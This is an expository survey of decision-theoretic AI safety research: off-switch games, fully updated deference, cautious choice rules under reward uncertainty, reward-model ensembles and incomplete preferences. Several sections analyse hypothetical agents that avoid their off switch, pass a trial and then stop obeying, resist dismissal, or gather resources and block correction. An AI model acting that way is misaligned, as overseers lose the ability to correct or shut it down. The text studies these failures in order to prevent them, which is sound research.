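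An off switch helps if the robot's code forces it to obey. The human can then order the safe action and shut down any robot that takes the risky one, for an expected total of 0.9. The switch does not help if the robot decides whether to obey it, because the faulty robot expects to lose reward by shutting down. The faulty robot will also avoid the place where the switch works if it can.

Carey tries two ways to change this incentive. If designers attach a large reward to being shut down, even robots without a fault shut down and achieve nothing. Designers could instead compensate the robot for exactly the reward it loses by shutting down. This works if avoiding the switch slightly reduces the robot's reward, but fails if avoiding it slightly increases that reward, for example because the robot can use the switch's parts for something else.

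The off-switch theorem doesn't apply to the faulty robot because the robot's credences are spread over the wrong set of reward functions, and more evidence will not correct them. A trial period of obedience may not reveal the fault. In another of Carey's examples, a robot cannot distinguish a good action from a bad one. Because it treats the two as one action, it predicts the human's orders perfectly and passes the trial. After the trial, it performs the bad action every time, so if the good action was shutting down, it never shuts down again.

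Carey chose the numbers to make the failure severe, so the examples do not show how common such failures would be. The sign error has this effect only because the robot is certain that the sign is right. Suppose the faulty robot instead gave a credence of 0.1 to the minus sign, and so 0.05 to the risky action being harmful. Carey assumes that the human errs less than 1% of the time, so she is at least 99 times as likely to order a shutdown if the action is harmful as if it is not. After such an order, the robot's odds that the action is harmful would rise from 1:19 to more than 5:1, and it would shut down.

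A little doubt would therefore have been enough, but somebody would have had to include the right doubt in advance. Carey points out that a robot would need to be uncertain about everything that could matter, and that reasoning over all possible worlds and reward functions is intractable. Carey would prefer a small shutdown module that can override the rest of the system and is simple enough for engineers to verify. The system must also have no incentive to remove or avoid the module. The compensation scheme met this requirement only when avoiding the switch had a downside.

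### Fully updated deference

Eliezer Yudkowsky's problem of fully updated deference is about what happens when an agent can learn everything the human knows about the right reward function. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes the problem as a response from Yudkowsky's organisation, MIRI, to the research agenda of CHAI, Russell's group at Berkeley.

Rob wouldn't need Alice's veto if he could learn what she wanted from her old bookings. Similarly, an agent that can learn from a human's behaviour may first avoid being switched off and later decide for itself.

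Suppose the travel user can dismiss the assistant and book for herself. She knows what she wants but misses the best offers, so she earns 8 if she cares about price and 5 if she cares about speed. The assistant expects dismissal to yield 6.35 on average. If it could only book a trip now, for an expected return of 4.5, it would prefer to be dismissed. But if it can first read her old messages to learn which she cares about, it expects 7.8 from staying. Even if it reads the messages correctly only 82% of the time, it does slightly better by staying. An agent that foresees this has a reason to resist dismissal while it is still uncertain.

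Once the agent has nothing more to learn, it acts as if it were certain of the averaged reward function. Making the agent believe that human behaviour reveals nothing about the right reward function would not solve this, because it would then have no more reason to defer to a human than to a faulty switch.

Defenders of reward uncertainty reply that an agent that has learned correctly no longer needs correcting. If the right reward function is among its candidates, the agent should treat an attempt to shut it down as strong evidence that it is doing something wrong. If it still expects to do better by continuing after weighing that evidence, it is probably right. Dismissing the assistant that can read the old messages, for example, would leave the user 1.45 points worse off on average.

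But people want an off switch in case the agent has not learned correctly. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* describes an AI system that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour and is unsure only which colour that is. The system has a reason to ask about colours but none to ask whether anyone wants paperclips. It expects to do better than people could under every reward function it considers, just as a correctly designed agent might. More evidence would only make it more confident about the colour.

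The reply therefore works only if designers have already given the agent suitable candidate reward functions and sound assumptions about how people's behaviour relates to what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument suggests that the agent cannot check those assumptions by observing behaviour. Designers mainly need an off switch when they are unsure of the assumptions, and in that case they cannot rely on reward uncertainty to keep it working.

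The travel assistant starts to resist dismissal well before it is certain what the user wants, because it finds better offers than she does. If she could book equally good trips herself, it would gain nothing by staying, however much it learned. An agent that is much more capable than the people it serves may therefore stop deferring while it is still quite unsure what they want. Some researchers who accept the argument above hope that agents will remain uncertain for a long time, while people improve their models of human preferences, but even lasting uncertainty may not keep such an agent deferring.

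## Does caution about reward functions make the agent safer?

If uncertainty about reward doesn't reliably make an agent defer, designers can try to make the agent more careful when it acts alone. A cautious agent may lower its estimate for the option that looks best, because that estimate is probably too high. It may avoid irreversible steps because it expects to learn more later. Or it may give extra weight to bad outcomes, as maximin does. An agent that averages over reward functions already has reason to lower its estimates and keep its options open, so only the extra weight on bad outcomes departs from the expected-reward rule.

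### Why the best-looking option disappoints

Suppose the travel site lists 100 night coaches, each worth 4 points to the user. The assistant's estimates of their value are right on average, with normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the 100 estimates will be about 6.5 on average. If the assistant books that coach, the user gets about 2.5 points less than the assistant expected. With 1,000 coaches, the gap grows to about 3.2 points. Decision theorists call this the optimiser's curse. Each estimate is unbiased, but choosing the highest favours options whose errors happen to be positive.

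The cure is to combine each estimate with what the agent knows about options of that kind. If the true values of tickets are normally distributed around a mean m with variance τ², and an estimate has an error variance of σ², then the expected value of the ticket is

m + [τ² / (τ² + σ²)] × (estimate − m).

Suppose tickets are worth 4 on average, with a standard deviation of 2. An estimate of 8 with a standard error of 3 shrinks to 5.2, while an estimate of 7 with a standard error of 1 shrinks only to 6.4, so the assistant should book the second ticket. If all the standard errors were equal, the ranking would stay the same, but the correction would still lower the top estimate. That could make asking the user or booking nothing the better choice.

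An agent with sound credences makes this correction automatically, without any aversion to risk, because it calculates each option's expected value given the estimate for that option. The accuracy of the correction depends on the agent's assumptions about typical values and errors. A cruder method is to subtract several standard deviations from every estimate, and to subtract more when there are more options. The largest of a million normally distributed errors is about five standard deviations above zero, but real errors often have fatter tails, so subtracting five may not be enough.

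### Keeping options open until a correction comes

Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, study an agent that will learn the right reward function at some later time. Until then it has only a probability distribution over the candidates. Let R̄ be their average, γ the discount factor, sᵢ the state at step i, and V*(s; R) the best return the agent can get from state s under R. If the correction comes at step t, the agent's early behaviour is worth the expected value of

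R̄(s₀) + γR̄(s₁) + … + γᵗ⁻¹R̄(sₜ₋₁) + γᵗ × (average of V*(sₜ; R) over the candidates).

The agent therefore balances average reward before the correction against its ability to pursue whichever reward function turns out to be right afterwards. When the time of the correction is uncertain, the agent averages this combined objective over the possible times. If the correction is far enough in the future, the objective reduces to maximising R̄.

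For example, the travel assistant could book the night coach now, for an average return of 4.5, or hold all the tickets in case the user says what she cares about. If there is a one in three chance that she will say so before sales close, holding has an average return of 7.8/3 + 4.5 × 2/3 = 5.6. The assistant should hold unless holding itself reduces the return by more than 1.1 points. It still chooses the plan with the highest average return, but the plans now include its response to her answer.

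Planning with hidden information generally takes an enormous amount of computation, but Turner and colleagues prove that this problem becomes an ordinary Markov decision process if the correction has the same probability p at every step. Before the correction, the agent can act as if the reward in state s were (1 − p) times R̄(s) plus p times the average of V*(s; R), and the discount factor were (1 − p)γ.

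Turner and colleagues used this theory to evaluate an existing method called attainable utility preservation. The method subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever an action changes how well the agent could pursue a set of other reward functions, compared with doing nothing. In the first of two grid worlds, the agent could reach its goal quickly by pushing a crate into a corner, where the crate would be stuck permanently. In the second, it could bump into a person pacing back and forth. They trained one agent with the penalty, using 20 random reward functions, and one without it. They then supposed that a correction arrived at step 10.

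Across 1,000 randomly drawn reward functions, the penalised agent scored higher on 78% in the crate world but only 49% in the other world. Turner and colleagues could not explain the difference. The penalised agent did far better under a reward function that punished the side effect, as expected, since the method was designed for such cases. More informatively, it lost little under the exact negative of that function, so its caution did not depend on having guessed the right goal.

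The theory assumes that the human announces the complete reward function at a time the agent cannot influence. Without that assumption, keeping options open can be dangerous. Turner and colleagues themselves warn that an agent that tries to keep many goals achievable may gather resources, move out of reach or stop people from correcting it.

### When two sources of evidence conflict

An agent keeps the right options open only if the reward functions it considers include the right one. *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) gives the example of Alice, who says she wants avocado toast but usually eats cake. A method that learns from her words assigns a high probability to her preferring toast, while a method that learns from her choices assigns a high probability to her preferring cake. At least one of these methods rests on a wrong assumption.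 Multiplying the two likelihoods, as Bayes' rule requires if both methods are sound, gives every reward function a tiny probability, and rescaling those probabilities to sum to one may produce nonsense.

Their method, Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD), retreats to a wider set of candidates in three steps:

- It draws a random proportion b between 0 and 1.
- It simulates a set of behaviours in which a fraction b comes from an agent that pursues the first reward function and the rest from an agent that pursues the second.
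- It infers a single reward function that would explain the whole set, as if one person had produced it.

Repeating these steps gives a distribution over reward functions. Krasheninnikov and colleagues prove that an agent that follows any function in this distribution gets at least as much true reward as one that follows the worse of the two original functions. This is the best possible guarantee of its kind, but it offers little protection if both original functions are badly wrong.

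One test of MIRD used a small kitchen where flour can become pasta or dough, dough can become cake or toast, and no step can be undone. The agent's planner lowered the value of any action that would reduce its ability to earn reward under the candidate reward functions. The first source gave cake a reward of 3, the second gave toast 3, and both gave pasta 1. With MIRD, the agent made dough, which kept cake and toast possible but ruled out pasta. A variant called MIRD-IF also considers reward functions that take the value of each food from either source separately. One of these gives cake and toast 0 and pasta 1, so the agent left the flour unused, which kept all three foods possible.

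Making dough is useful progress if one source is wholly right, but a mistake if each source has overrated its favourite food. A wider set of candidate reward functions protects against more errors but leaves the agent less able to act, a trade-off that Krasheninnikov and colleagues describe as unavoidable.

A badly chosen spread can also make the agent reject an outcome that both sources favour. In one test, the sources gave cake rewards of about 0.1 and 1. A simple method that placed a bell curve around their average of 0.55 gave about a 22% chance that cake was bad, so the agent refused to bake one, while an agent using MIRD did bake it. In another test, one source favoured cake and the other toast, with rewards of very different sizes. Adding the two functions always led to toast, while agents using MIRD and MIRD-IF more often stopped at dough. Occasionally these agents did nothing, because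 the inference step had given dough a negative reward. Each test used five random seeds in one toy kitchen, so the results are illustrations rather than estimates of how often the method works.

### Planning for the worst reward function

In the work on inverse reward design described at the start, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a risk-averse rule. They sampled reward functions from the robot's credences about the intended one, and the robot chose the route with the best return under the worst sample. They trained it on maps of 70% dirt and 30% grass, then tested it on maps that were 5% lava. In the harder tests, the robot had no lava detector and received only 50 numbers describing each patch of ground.

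The cautious robot entered lava less often than a robot that took the written reward function literally. It did so even without a lava detector, because it gave reward functions that penalise the unfamiliar readings the same probability as the written one. Both robots did worse when a classifier first labelled each patch as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target. This early result from 2017 shows that a robot can avoid a hazard its designer forgot. But the robot avoids unfamiliar things in general, so it would also avoid good ones, such as a giant pot of gold, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note.

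Worst-case planning also depends on where each reward function's zero point is set. Adding a constant to a reward function changes no preferences and doesn't affect an agent that averages over the reward functions, but it can change which function is worst for a policy. The travel table shows how severe this effect is if we measure every return relative to what one particular policy would earn.

| Returns measured relative to | Worst for A | Worst for B | Worst for C | Worst for D | Maximin picks |
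|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero, as in the original table | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3.5 | D |
| Night coach (A) | 0 | −10 | −4 | −6.5 | A |
| Direct flight (B) | −6 | 0 | −3 | −2.5 | B |
| Ordinary train (C) | −3 | −6 | 0 | −2.5 | C |
| Express train (D) | −3.5 | −3.5 | −0.5 | 0 | D |
| Best return under each function | −6 | −10 | −4 | −6.5 | C |

Maximin chooses whichever policy serves as the reference point, because no policy beats another under both reward functions. The last row is minimax regret, which is maximin with the best available return as its reference point. If the reference point is doing nothing, a maximin agent acts only when some action is at least as good as inaction under every candidate reward function. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues got their best results by using the average behaviour from training as the reference point, but suspected that this worked because their test maps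 resembled the training maps.

Some rules lie between averaging and maximin. One, conditional value at risk, averages only over the worst part of the distribution. An agent that imitates demonstrations can apply it to all the reward functions that fit the demonstrations. For the travel assistant, suppose the rule averages over the worst 80% of the credence for each policy. For C, this includes all of the 0.55 credence under which it earns 3 and a further 0.25 under which it earns 6, for an average of 3.94. D scores 3.5, A 3.13 and B 2.63, so the assistant books C. It would book A if the rule covered more than about 96% of the credence, and D if it covered less than 66%.

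Another compromise subtracts a multiple of the spread from the mean. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) compares two cautious planners in the same environment. One takes the worst of 100 sampled rewards, and the other subtracts 100 times the variance of each state's reward. Someone has to choose the number of samples, the multiplier or the size of the tail, because the candidate reward functions and the credences in them do not determine these values.

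### Training against the largest regret

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* tests a cautious rule, minimax regret, during the training of a simulated mouse that should find cheese in a maze. In nearly all the training mazes the cheese is in the top left corner, so a mouse that always runs there earns almost the highest possible average return. Under minimax regret, an adversary looks for mazes where the mouse falls furthest short of what it could have earned, so it keeps presenting mazes with the cheese elsewhere.

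Ordinary training for average return produced mice that went to the corner unless about 10% of the training mazes had the cheese elsewhere. All the regret-based methods succeeded when 1% did. The most advanced method edited difficult mazes to produce similar ones and calculated the best possible return exactly. It worked well in all three tasks at every non-zero proportion tested, down to one maze in 100,000.

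Outside a toy world, trainers rarely know the best possible return, so a more practical version estimated it as the highest return the mouse had achieved in a given maze. In a task where the mouse collected keys to open chests, this estimate was often too low. That misled the adversary, and the maze-editing method did worse than ordinary training. Maximin can fail in another way, because an adversary that looks for low returns can keep choosing mazes where no route leads to the cheese, and the mouse learns nothing from them.

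These results transfer only partly to reward uncertainty. The mouse can see where the cheese is, so a single policy can have zero regret in every maze. The travel assistant cannot see which reward function is right, and without more information, its largest regret is at least 4 whichever of the four policies it chooses. In the mazes, minimax regret forces the mouse to learn something it can observe. The assistant cannot avoid some regret, and minimax regret only determines how that regret is spread across the reward functions. The experiments also assume that the reward signal is correct in the rare mazes, which designers of a value learner cannot take for granted.

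### Several reward models instead of one

Developers who train language models with human feedback can apply the same rules by training several reward models instead of one. Each model starts from a different random state or is trained on a different part of the data. The training program scores every response with all the models and combines the scores. Taking the mean applies the expected-reward rule with equal credences, and taking the minimum applies maximin. A third method subtracts a multiple of the scores' spread from their mean. If R_cheap and R_fast were two such models, the mean would select A, the minimum would select D, and the mean minus half a standard deviation would select C.

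Models trained separately are expected to score unfamiliar responses differently, so a response that exploits one model's mistake should score badly with another. This cannot work for mistakes that all the models share. Suppose that 1,000 responses are equally good, and that each score contains a shared error and an error peculiar to the model, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. With one reward model, the top-scoring response is overrated by about 4.6 points on average. Averaging four models reduces this to 3.6. With infinitely many models, it would still be 3.2, because the shared error remains. Taking the minimum score does not remove the shared error either, because that error shifts every model's score equally. The models may give similar scores to a response that they all overrate, so a small spread does not show that the scores are accurate.

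Reward models trained on the same comparisons are likely to share errors. In the experiments on alignment tampering, for example, the reward model trained on the judges' comparisons learned to reward mentions of AI. Other reward models trained on those comparisons would tend to do the same, so their agreement would not be evidence that mentions of AI should be rewarded.

Limiting how hard the agent optimises offers some protection against shared errors. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) model an agent that knows its environment perfectly and maximises a fixed, imperfect reward function. They compare it with an uninformed agent, such as a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained network. That robot falls over, so it is useless but does little damage. A superintelligent robot that maximised a random reward function might rearrange the world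 into something nobody wants.

Marklund and colleagues prove a lower bound on how many bits of information about people's preferences the reward function must contain for a capable agent to stay above a safety threshold. The bound is the product of two factors. One grows as the results of optimising a random reward function fall further below the threshold. The other is 1/p, where p is the average chance, across environments, that a capable agent could bring about the most attainable outcome. When each outcome is rarely attainable, the reward function has to identify a great many safe alternatives. They suggest that, for a coding agent, describing one outcome might take terabytes and the designer might need to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

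The theorem assumes that knowing the value of one outcome doesn't help predict the value of others, which makes the task much harder than it would be for a learner that generalises. A second theorem allows groups of similar outcomes to share a value, but it still assumes that the groups are independent.

Carefully averaging over reward functions given the designer's message would not avoid the problem, since the theorem's fixed reward function may already be that exact average. But the agent in the model ignores the evidence in the world about what people want. People have already arranged much of their surroundings to suit themselves, so large changes are more likely to harm than to help them. An agent with a sound prior that used this evidence would do at least as well on average as one that ignored it, because it could always copy the other agent's policy. Its caution would come from better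 credences rather than a different choice rule.

Marklund and colleagues prove that an agent with a fixed reward function can do better with limited optimisation than with none. They penalise the agent for moving away from the uninformed policies. Under a mild condition, some combination of penalty and reward function beats those policies, however little information the reward function contains. The theorem does not provide a way to find either. Developers already do something similar when they keep a language model close to its pretrained version or stop training early. These restrictions also limit how much good the model can do, so Marklund and colleagues suggest continuing to learn people's preferences while the agent acts.

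### Paralysis, missing candidates and wasted reward

Cautious rules can stop an agent from doing anything useful. If the list of candidates contains a reward function and its exact negative, and inaction is worth zero under both, any action worth more than zero under one is worth less than zero under the other. Maximin will then never choose such an action over doing nothing. Averaging would cancel the pair, so the choice would depend on the remaining candidates. A maximin agent may also refuse to gather the information that would let it act, as the earlier example of an unreliable answer showed.

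A designer could remove the far-fetched candidates, but maximin gives a candidate with a credence of 0.001 as much influence as one with 0.9. If we added a third reward function with a credence of 0.001, under which the express train earns 0 and the other policies earn 5, the assistant would switch from D to C. Sampling reward functions does not solve this problem, because the choice then depends partly on luck. A reward function with a credence of 0.01 has a 63% chance of appearing at least once among 100 samples, so one robot might cross the lava while an otherwise identical one avoids it.

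Leaving out a candidate reward function can be worse. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that their method cannot be expected to work unless the prior includes a reasonable approximation of the true reward function. If the robot described terrain only by its red, green and blue colour values, and considered only weighted sums of them, probably none of its candidates would express what Alice wants. It could then drive into lava even while avoiding the worst case on its list.

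Caution can also lead an agent to choose an option that is worse under every candidate reward function. Suppose an assistant scores each option by its mean return minus two standard deviations, and a free upgrade raises the express train's returns from (3.5, 3.5) to (4, 8). The upgrade is better under both reward functions, but it lowers the train's score from 3.5 to 2.2 because the returns now differ, so the assistant would turn it down.

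Maximin never chooses a policy if another on its list is better under every candidate reward function, but if the list leaves out mixtures, it can choose a policy that a mixture would beat under every candidate. Like the earlier mixture of A and B, choosing B with probability 0.3 and C with probability 0.7 beats the express train under both reward functions, with expected returns of (4.2, 3.9). The same loss occurs without randomising if the assistant books ten trips for the same user and applies maximin to each separately. It books the express train every time and earns 35 points under either reward function. Three direct flights and seven ordinary trains would have earned 42 under R_cheap and 39 under R_fast.

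## Can the agent leave some policies unranked and still choose coherently?

Under the rules so far, the travel assistant compares every pair of policies on any given list and judges either that one is better or that the two are equally good. But its evidence may give it no good reason to rank the night coach above the direct flight, below it, or equal to it. Preferences with such gaps are incomplete, so they violate the first von Neumann–Morgenstern axiom.

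A small improvement to one option can show whether the assistant considers two options equally good or can't rank them. Suppose a discount and a quicker road raise the night coach's returns from (10, 0) to (10.5, 0.5). An assistant that considered the coach and the flight equally good would now have to prefer the coach, while one that couldn't rank them may still be unable to.

An agent with gaps in its ranking can't always name a best policy. Theorists therefore describe its choices with a choice function C, which takes any finite set of options S and returns the subset C(S) that the agent finds acceptable, rejecting the rest. *Interpreting, Axiomatising and Representing Coherent Choice Functions in Terms of Desirability* (De Bock and De Cooman, 2019) interprets rejecting an option to mean that the agent considers some other option in the set strictly better, though it may not know which.

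### Choosing in stages

Choices can be consistent without being complete. Benavoli and colleagues take path independence as a minimal requirement of rationality:

C(S ∪ T) = C(C(S) ∪ T).

If the assistant first narrows down the options in S and then compares those that remain with the options in T, it must end up with the same policies as if it had considered all the options at once.

Minimax regret fails this test when the very fast flight E, with returns of (0, 12), is added. Choosing among all five policies, the assistant picks D, as we saw. But if it has already narrowed the original four down to C, it compares only C with E and picks E, because E's largest regret is 6 and C's is 9.

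Two simpler conditions together guarantee path independence. Sen's condition α requires that an option the agent rejects from a set stays rejected when more options are added. Aizerman's condition requires that removing rejected options never makes another rejected option acceptable. Sen's condition ensures that every acceptable member of S ∪ T survives the first stage, so that stage removes only options the agent would have rejected anyway. Aizerman's condition ensures that removing them doesn't make any other rejected option acceptable. Minimax regret violates Sen's condition because it rejects D from the original list but accepts D once E is added.

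Neither condition requires the agent to rank every pair, so an agent can drop completeness and still pass a demanding test of consistency.

### Maximality and E-admissibility

Suppose the assistant considers a range of credences in R_cheap reasonable instead of committing to 0.45. Maximality rejects a policy only if a single rival has a higher expected return under every credence in the range. E-admissibility, proposed by the philosopher Isaac Levi, keeps a policy only if it has the highest expected return under at least one credence in the range.

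| Credence in R_cheap | Maximality keeps | E-admissibility keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Anything from 0 to 1 | A, B, C, D | A, B, C |
| From 0.2 to 0.4 | B, C | B, C |
| From 0.4 to 0.5 | A, C | A, C |
| Exactly 0.45 | A | A |

If every credence from 0 to 1 is allowed, maximality eliminates a policy only if another policy is better under both reward functions. No policy in the table is better than another under both, so all four remain. E-admissibility keeps A, B and C because each is best for some of these credences (C only between 1/3 and 3/7). It rejects D, the express train, because D is never best.

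The night coach beats the express train if the credence is above 0.35, and the flight beats it if the credence is below about 0.42. At least one of the two therefore beats the express train whatever the credence, but neither does so at every credence. An assistant that uses E-admissibility will reject the express train when both the night coach and the flight are available, and accept it when only one of them is. A list of preferences between pairs can't express this judgement, so a choice function can contain more information than any such list.

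Maximality would also reject D if the assistant could randomise, because a mixture of A and B beats D under both reward functions. So whether maximality rejects D depends on whether the list includes mixtures of policies already on it. The mixing or convexity axiom forbids this dependence. If an agent rejects an option when mixtures are on the list, it must also reject that option when they are not. Van Camp, De Cooman and Miranda (2017), in *Lexicographic Choice Functions*, call the axiom hard to reconcile with maximality. An assistant that books many trips can get the same average as the mixture by alternating between A and B, which weakens the defence that an agent unable to randomise has no mixture to take.

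Benavoli and colleagues also use a stricter rule that keeps an option only if it is best under at least one individual reward function. In the travel table, this rule keeps A and B but drops the ordinary train, even though it is the only compromise that is best for some credence.

### What coherence amounts to without completeness

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem represents an agent's preferences with a single utility function if they satisfy certain axioms. One of these, completeness, requires the agent to be able to compare every pair of options. Several theorems drop this axiom, and each replaces the single function with a set of utility functions.

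Zaffalon and Miranda (2015), in *Desirability and the birth of incomplete preferences*, start with a strict preference ≻ between prospects whose prizes may depend on an uncertain state of the world. They require that nothing is better than itself, that ≻ is transitive, and that it satisfies independence. They also assume a worst outcome. If a form of continuity holds as well, then there is a closed, convex set M of expectations such that, apart from some obvious preferences,

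P ≻ Q if and only if E(P) > E(Q) for every E in M.

Each expectation combines beliefs with values, since its weight on a prize x in a state ω is the probability of ω multiplied by the utility of x in that state. If M contains only one expectation, the agent is an ordinary maximiser of expected utility.

The travel table shows why the obvious preferences need separate treatment. Suppose a discount raises the ordinary train from (6, 3) to (7, 3). Any sensible assistant prefers the discounted train to the ordinary one, and the ordinary one to a cancelled trip worth (0, 0). The usual continuity axiom then requires some gamble between the discounted train and a cancelled trip to beat the ordinary train. But any chance of cancellation lowers the return under R_fast below 3, so an assistant that ranks policies only when both reward functions agree would violate the axiom. Zaffalon and Miranda weaken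 the axiom by exempting preferences that every rational agent shares.

Their theorem is about pairs of prospects. In 2010, Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane proved a result about choice from sets of any finite size. As Van Camp and colleagues restate it, a choice function satisfies their coherence axioms, which include mixing and continuity, if and only if there is a non-empty set 𝒮 of pairs (p, u), each a probability and a utility function, such that

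π is in C(S) if and only if, for some (p, u) in 𝒮, π maximises the p-expected value of u over S.

This is E-admissibility with utilities that may vary along with the probabilities. It suits an agent that is unsure of the scales of its reward functions as well as its credences. Suppose the assistant is confident of its credences of 0.45 and 0.55 but thinks a point of speed could be worth anything from one to ten points of price. Its effective weight on R_cheap then ranges from about 0.08 to 0.45, so A, B and C are all acceptable. The assistant doesn't have to pick a normalisation method, which would have turned that doubt into a definite answer.

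De Bock and De Cooman obtain a more general result from weaker axioms. The agent must accept something from every non-empty set, reject whatever is plainly worse than another option, and satisfy Sen's condition. Adding the same amount to every option must change nothing. The last axiom concerns sets that each contain something better than the status quo, even if the agent can't say what. If we take one option from each of two such sets in every possible way, and combine each pair with non-negative weights that aren't both zero, the set of combinations must contain something better than the status quo too. A choice function meets these conditions if and only if there is a set 𝒟 of coherent strict rankings, which may themselves have gaps, such that

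C(S) = the options in S that are unbeaten in S according to at least one ranking in 𝒟.

Maximality corresponds to a single incomplete ranking, and E-admissibility to many rankings, each based on comparing expected values. If we add the mixing axiom and continuity, the rankings in 𝒟 come from a closed set of expectations, which need not be convex. An assistant whose set contained only the credences 0 and 1, for example, would keep A and B but not C.

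These theorems establish that an agent with gaps can be coherent in a precise sense. They leave open whether it can avoid exploitation.

### The money pump against incomplete preferences

The usual money pump needs cyclic preferences, but another version needs only a pair of options that the agent can't rank. Suppose the assistant has booked the night coach, A, and can't rank it against the flight, B. A broker offers to swap A for B, and the assistant accepts because B is no worse. The broker then offers to swap B for the night coach with a booking fee, which lowers the coach's reward by one point under either reward function, to (9, −1). The assistant can't rank this against B either, so it may accept again. If it does, it ends up with its original ticket and one point less reward under either function.

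The assistant doesn't prefer to make either trade, whereas a traveller with cyclic preferences prefers each new ticket to the last. Incomplete preferences therefore only permit a loss, and how serious that is depends on whether rational preferences should rule out such losses or merely not require them. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, claims that there are compelling money-pump arguments for completeness, transitivity and independence.

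An agent could protect itself by vetoing any trade that makes it worse off under at least one of its reward functions. The assistant would then keep its coach ticket and refuse the flight. But suppose the broker would later have offered to exchange the flight for the improved coach ticket, worth (10.5, 0.5). By refusing the flight, the assistant is left with its original ticket when it could have had one that is better under both reward functions. The forum post *Why Not Subagents* uses such cases to argue that an agent that avoids dominated strategies must maximise a utility function. In a comment on the post, the philosopher Elliott Thornley agrees that the veto rule fails but objects that the post considers no other rule.

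Thornley would instead let the agent trade freely between unranked options, as long as it never chooses an option that it ranks below one it has already turned down. Once the assistant has swapped the coach (A) for the flight, it must refuse the coach with the booking fee, which it ranks below A. It therefore keeps the flight, and the money pump fails.

One drawback of this protection is that the assistant must remember every option it has declined. Two assistants with the same ticket, preferences and offer may have to act differently because one of them once declined a cheaper coach. Critics of resolute choice object to the same kind of dependence on forgone options. The rule also covers only options already declined, so it doesn't stop the assistant from refusing the flight and missing the improved coach. To avoid that loss, the assistant has to know what offers are coming and compare complete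 plans.

The assistant has less freedom once it compares complete plans. Suppose it has to book two trips, and A, B and C are acceptable for each. If it books a coach for one and a flight for the other, it earns a total of (10, 6). Two ordinary trains would have earned (12, 6), which is better under R_cheap and no worse under R_fast. Each booking is acceptable separately, but together they are a mistake because no single credence makes both best. The assistant can mix coaches with ordinary trains, which tie at a credence of 3/7, or flights with ordinary trains, which tie at 1/3, but it can't mix coaches with flights. Over a long series of trips, it has to book as if it had settled on one credence.

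Sami Petersen's post *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* calls this effect trammelling, meaning that an agent's permissible options shrink as it makes repeated choices. Petersen argues that trammelling does not occur if the agent knows what choices it will face or has probabilities for them, and that it is limited if some choices are unforeseen. A critic replied that planning merely moves all the trammelling to the start, because the agent picks a plan and then behaves as though its preferences were complete.

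Both sides can be right, because one considers all the plans the assistant could choose and the other considers only the plan it does choose. Before it books anything, the assistant may choose two coaches, two flights or two ordinary trains. After it has chosen, an observer could explain everything it does with a single set of weights. This agrees with the earlier result that any undominated policy maximises some weighted sum of returns if the agent may randomise. The assistant differs visibly from an agent with a single set of weights only in what else it could have chosen, or when a small improvement to one plan doesn't decide which plan it should choose.

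### Getting from several acceptable policies to one

A coherent choice function can leave an agent with several acceptable options, but the agent must still pick one. De Bock and De Cooman (2018) note in *A Desirability-Based Axiomatisation for Coherent Choice Functions* that this takes more information or a secondary criterion. The secondary criterion can bring back the inconsistency that the choice function avoided.

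Suppose the assistant uses E-admissibility and then applies maximin to the options that remain. Given A, B and D together, it rejects D and chooses between A and B. But if it first compares only A and D, both are E-admissible, and the assistant picks D by maximin. It picks D again when it then compares D with B. Comparing the tickets in pairs rather than all at once therefore changes whether the assistant books the express train.

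Any rule that always picks exactly one option and satisfies path independence must rank all the options in a single order. If it picked A over B, B over C and C over A, then whatever it picked from all three would lose to one of the others in a pair, which violates Sen's condition. An agent that always picks one option must therefore either behave as if its preferences were complete or let its choice depend on something besides the options, such as chance, its own history or a person's decision. An obvious approach for a value learner is to ask the user which of the acceptable policies she wants.

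### When people have to rank what they cannot compare

The assistant may leave policies unranked only because it doesn't know how the user ranks them, in which case more evidence could fill the gaps. But the user's own preferences may also have gaps, and evidence can't supply a ranking she doesn't have. Philosophers distinguish two such cases. In *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy*, Gustafsson considers someone who can't judge either of two careers, as a lawyer or as a clarinettist, to be at least as good as the other. Her preferences may be incomplete, or it may be indeterminate which preference she has. Gustafsson argues that this difference is crucial to the money-pump argument for transitivity.

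People who give feedback on language models usually see two responses and have to pick one. Benavoli and colleagues ask what a learner would infer from such choices if the person could not really compare the options. They assume that she has two utility functions and settles each forced choice by averaging them with a weight that varies from one occasion to the next. The weight is drawn from a beta distribution with mean t, and a higher value of s makes it vary less. Let Δ₁ and Δ₂ be the advantages of option x over option y under the two utilities. If s is large, she picks x with a probability of about

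Φ( [tΔ₁ + (1 − t)Δ₂] / (τ × |Δ₁ − Δ₂|) ), where τ² = t(1 − t)/s

and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

For the travel user, let the two utilities be R_cheap and R_fast, with t = 0.45 and s = 20. In the choice between the coach and the flight, Δ₁ is 10 and Δ₂ is −6, so she picks the coach about 75% of the time and the flight otherwise. If one ticket is better on both price and speed, she always picks it, because its utility is higher under every weight.

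An agent that assumes a single utility function will read the user's reversals as mistakes. This makes a rational user look only boundedly rational, which weakens the agent's reason to defer to her. That reason disappears if the agent makes only point predictions. In simulations of ordinary noisy choices, with 1,000 games of 30 preferences each, an agent of that kind never deferred.

They conclude that current methods of aligning language models are flawed from the start, because the data can't record the answer "I can't compare these". The argument supports only a weaker claim, that forced choices can make a rational person look careless, given a plausible model of how she breaks deadlocks. How much this distorts a trained model depends on how often annotators face responses they can't compare, and the theorem doesn't establish how often that happens.

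Their remedy is to let people leave options unranked and have the agent learn several utility functions. They prove that if the human is rational, no other action then dominates deferring. This is a weaker guarantee than in the original off-switch game, where deferring was always at least as good as acting. If the proposed action is better under one utility function and worse under another, acting may also be undominated, and the agent again needs a way to choose between them.

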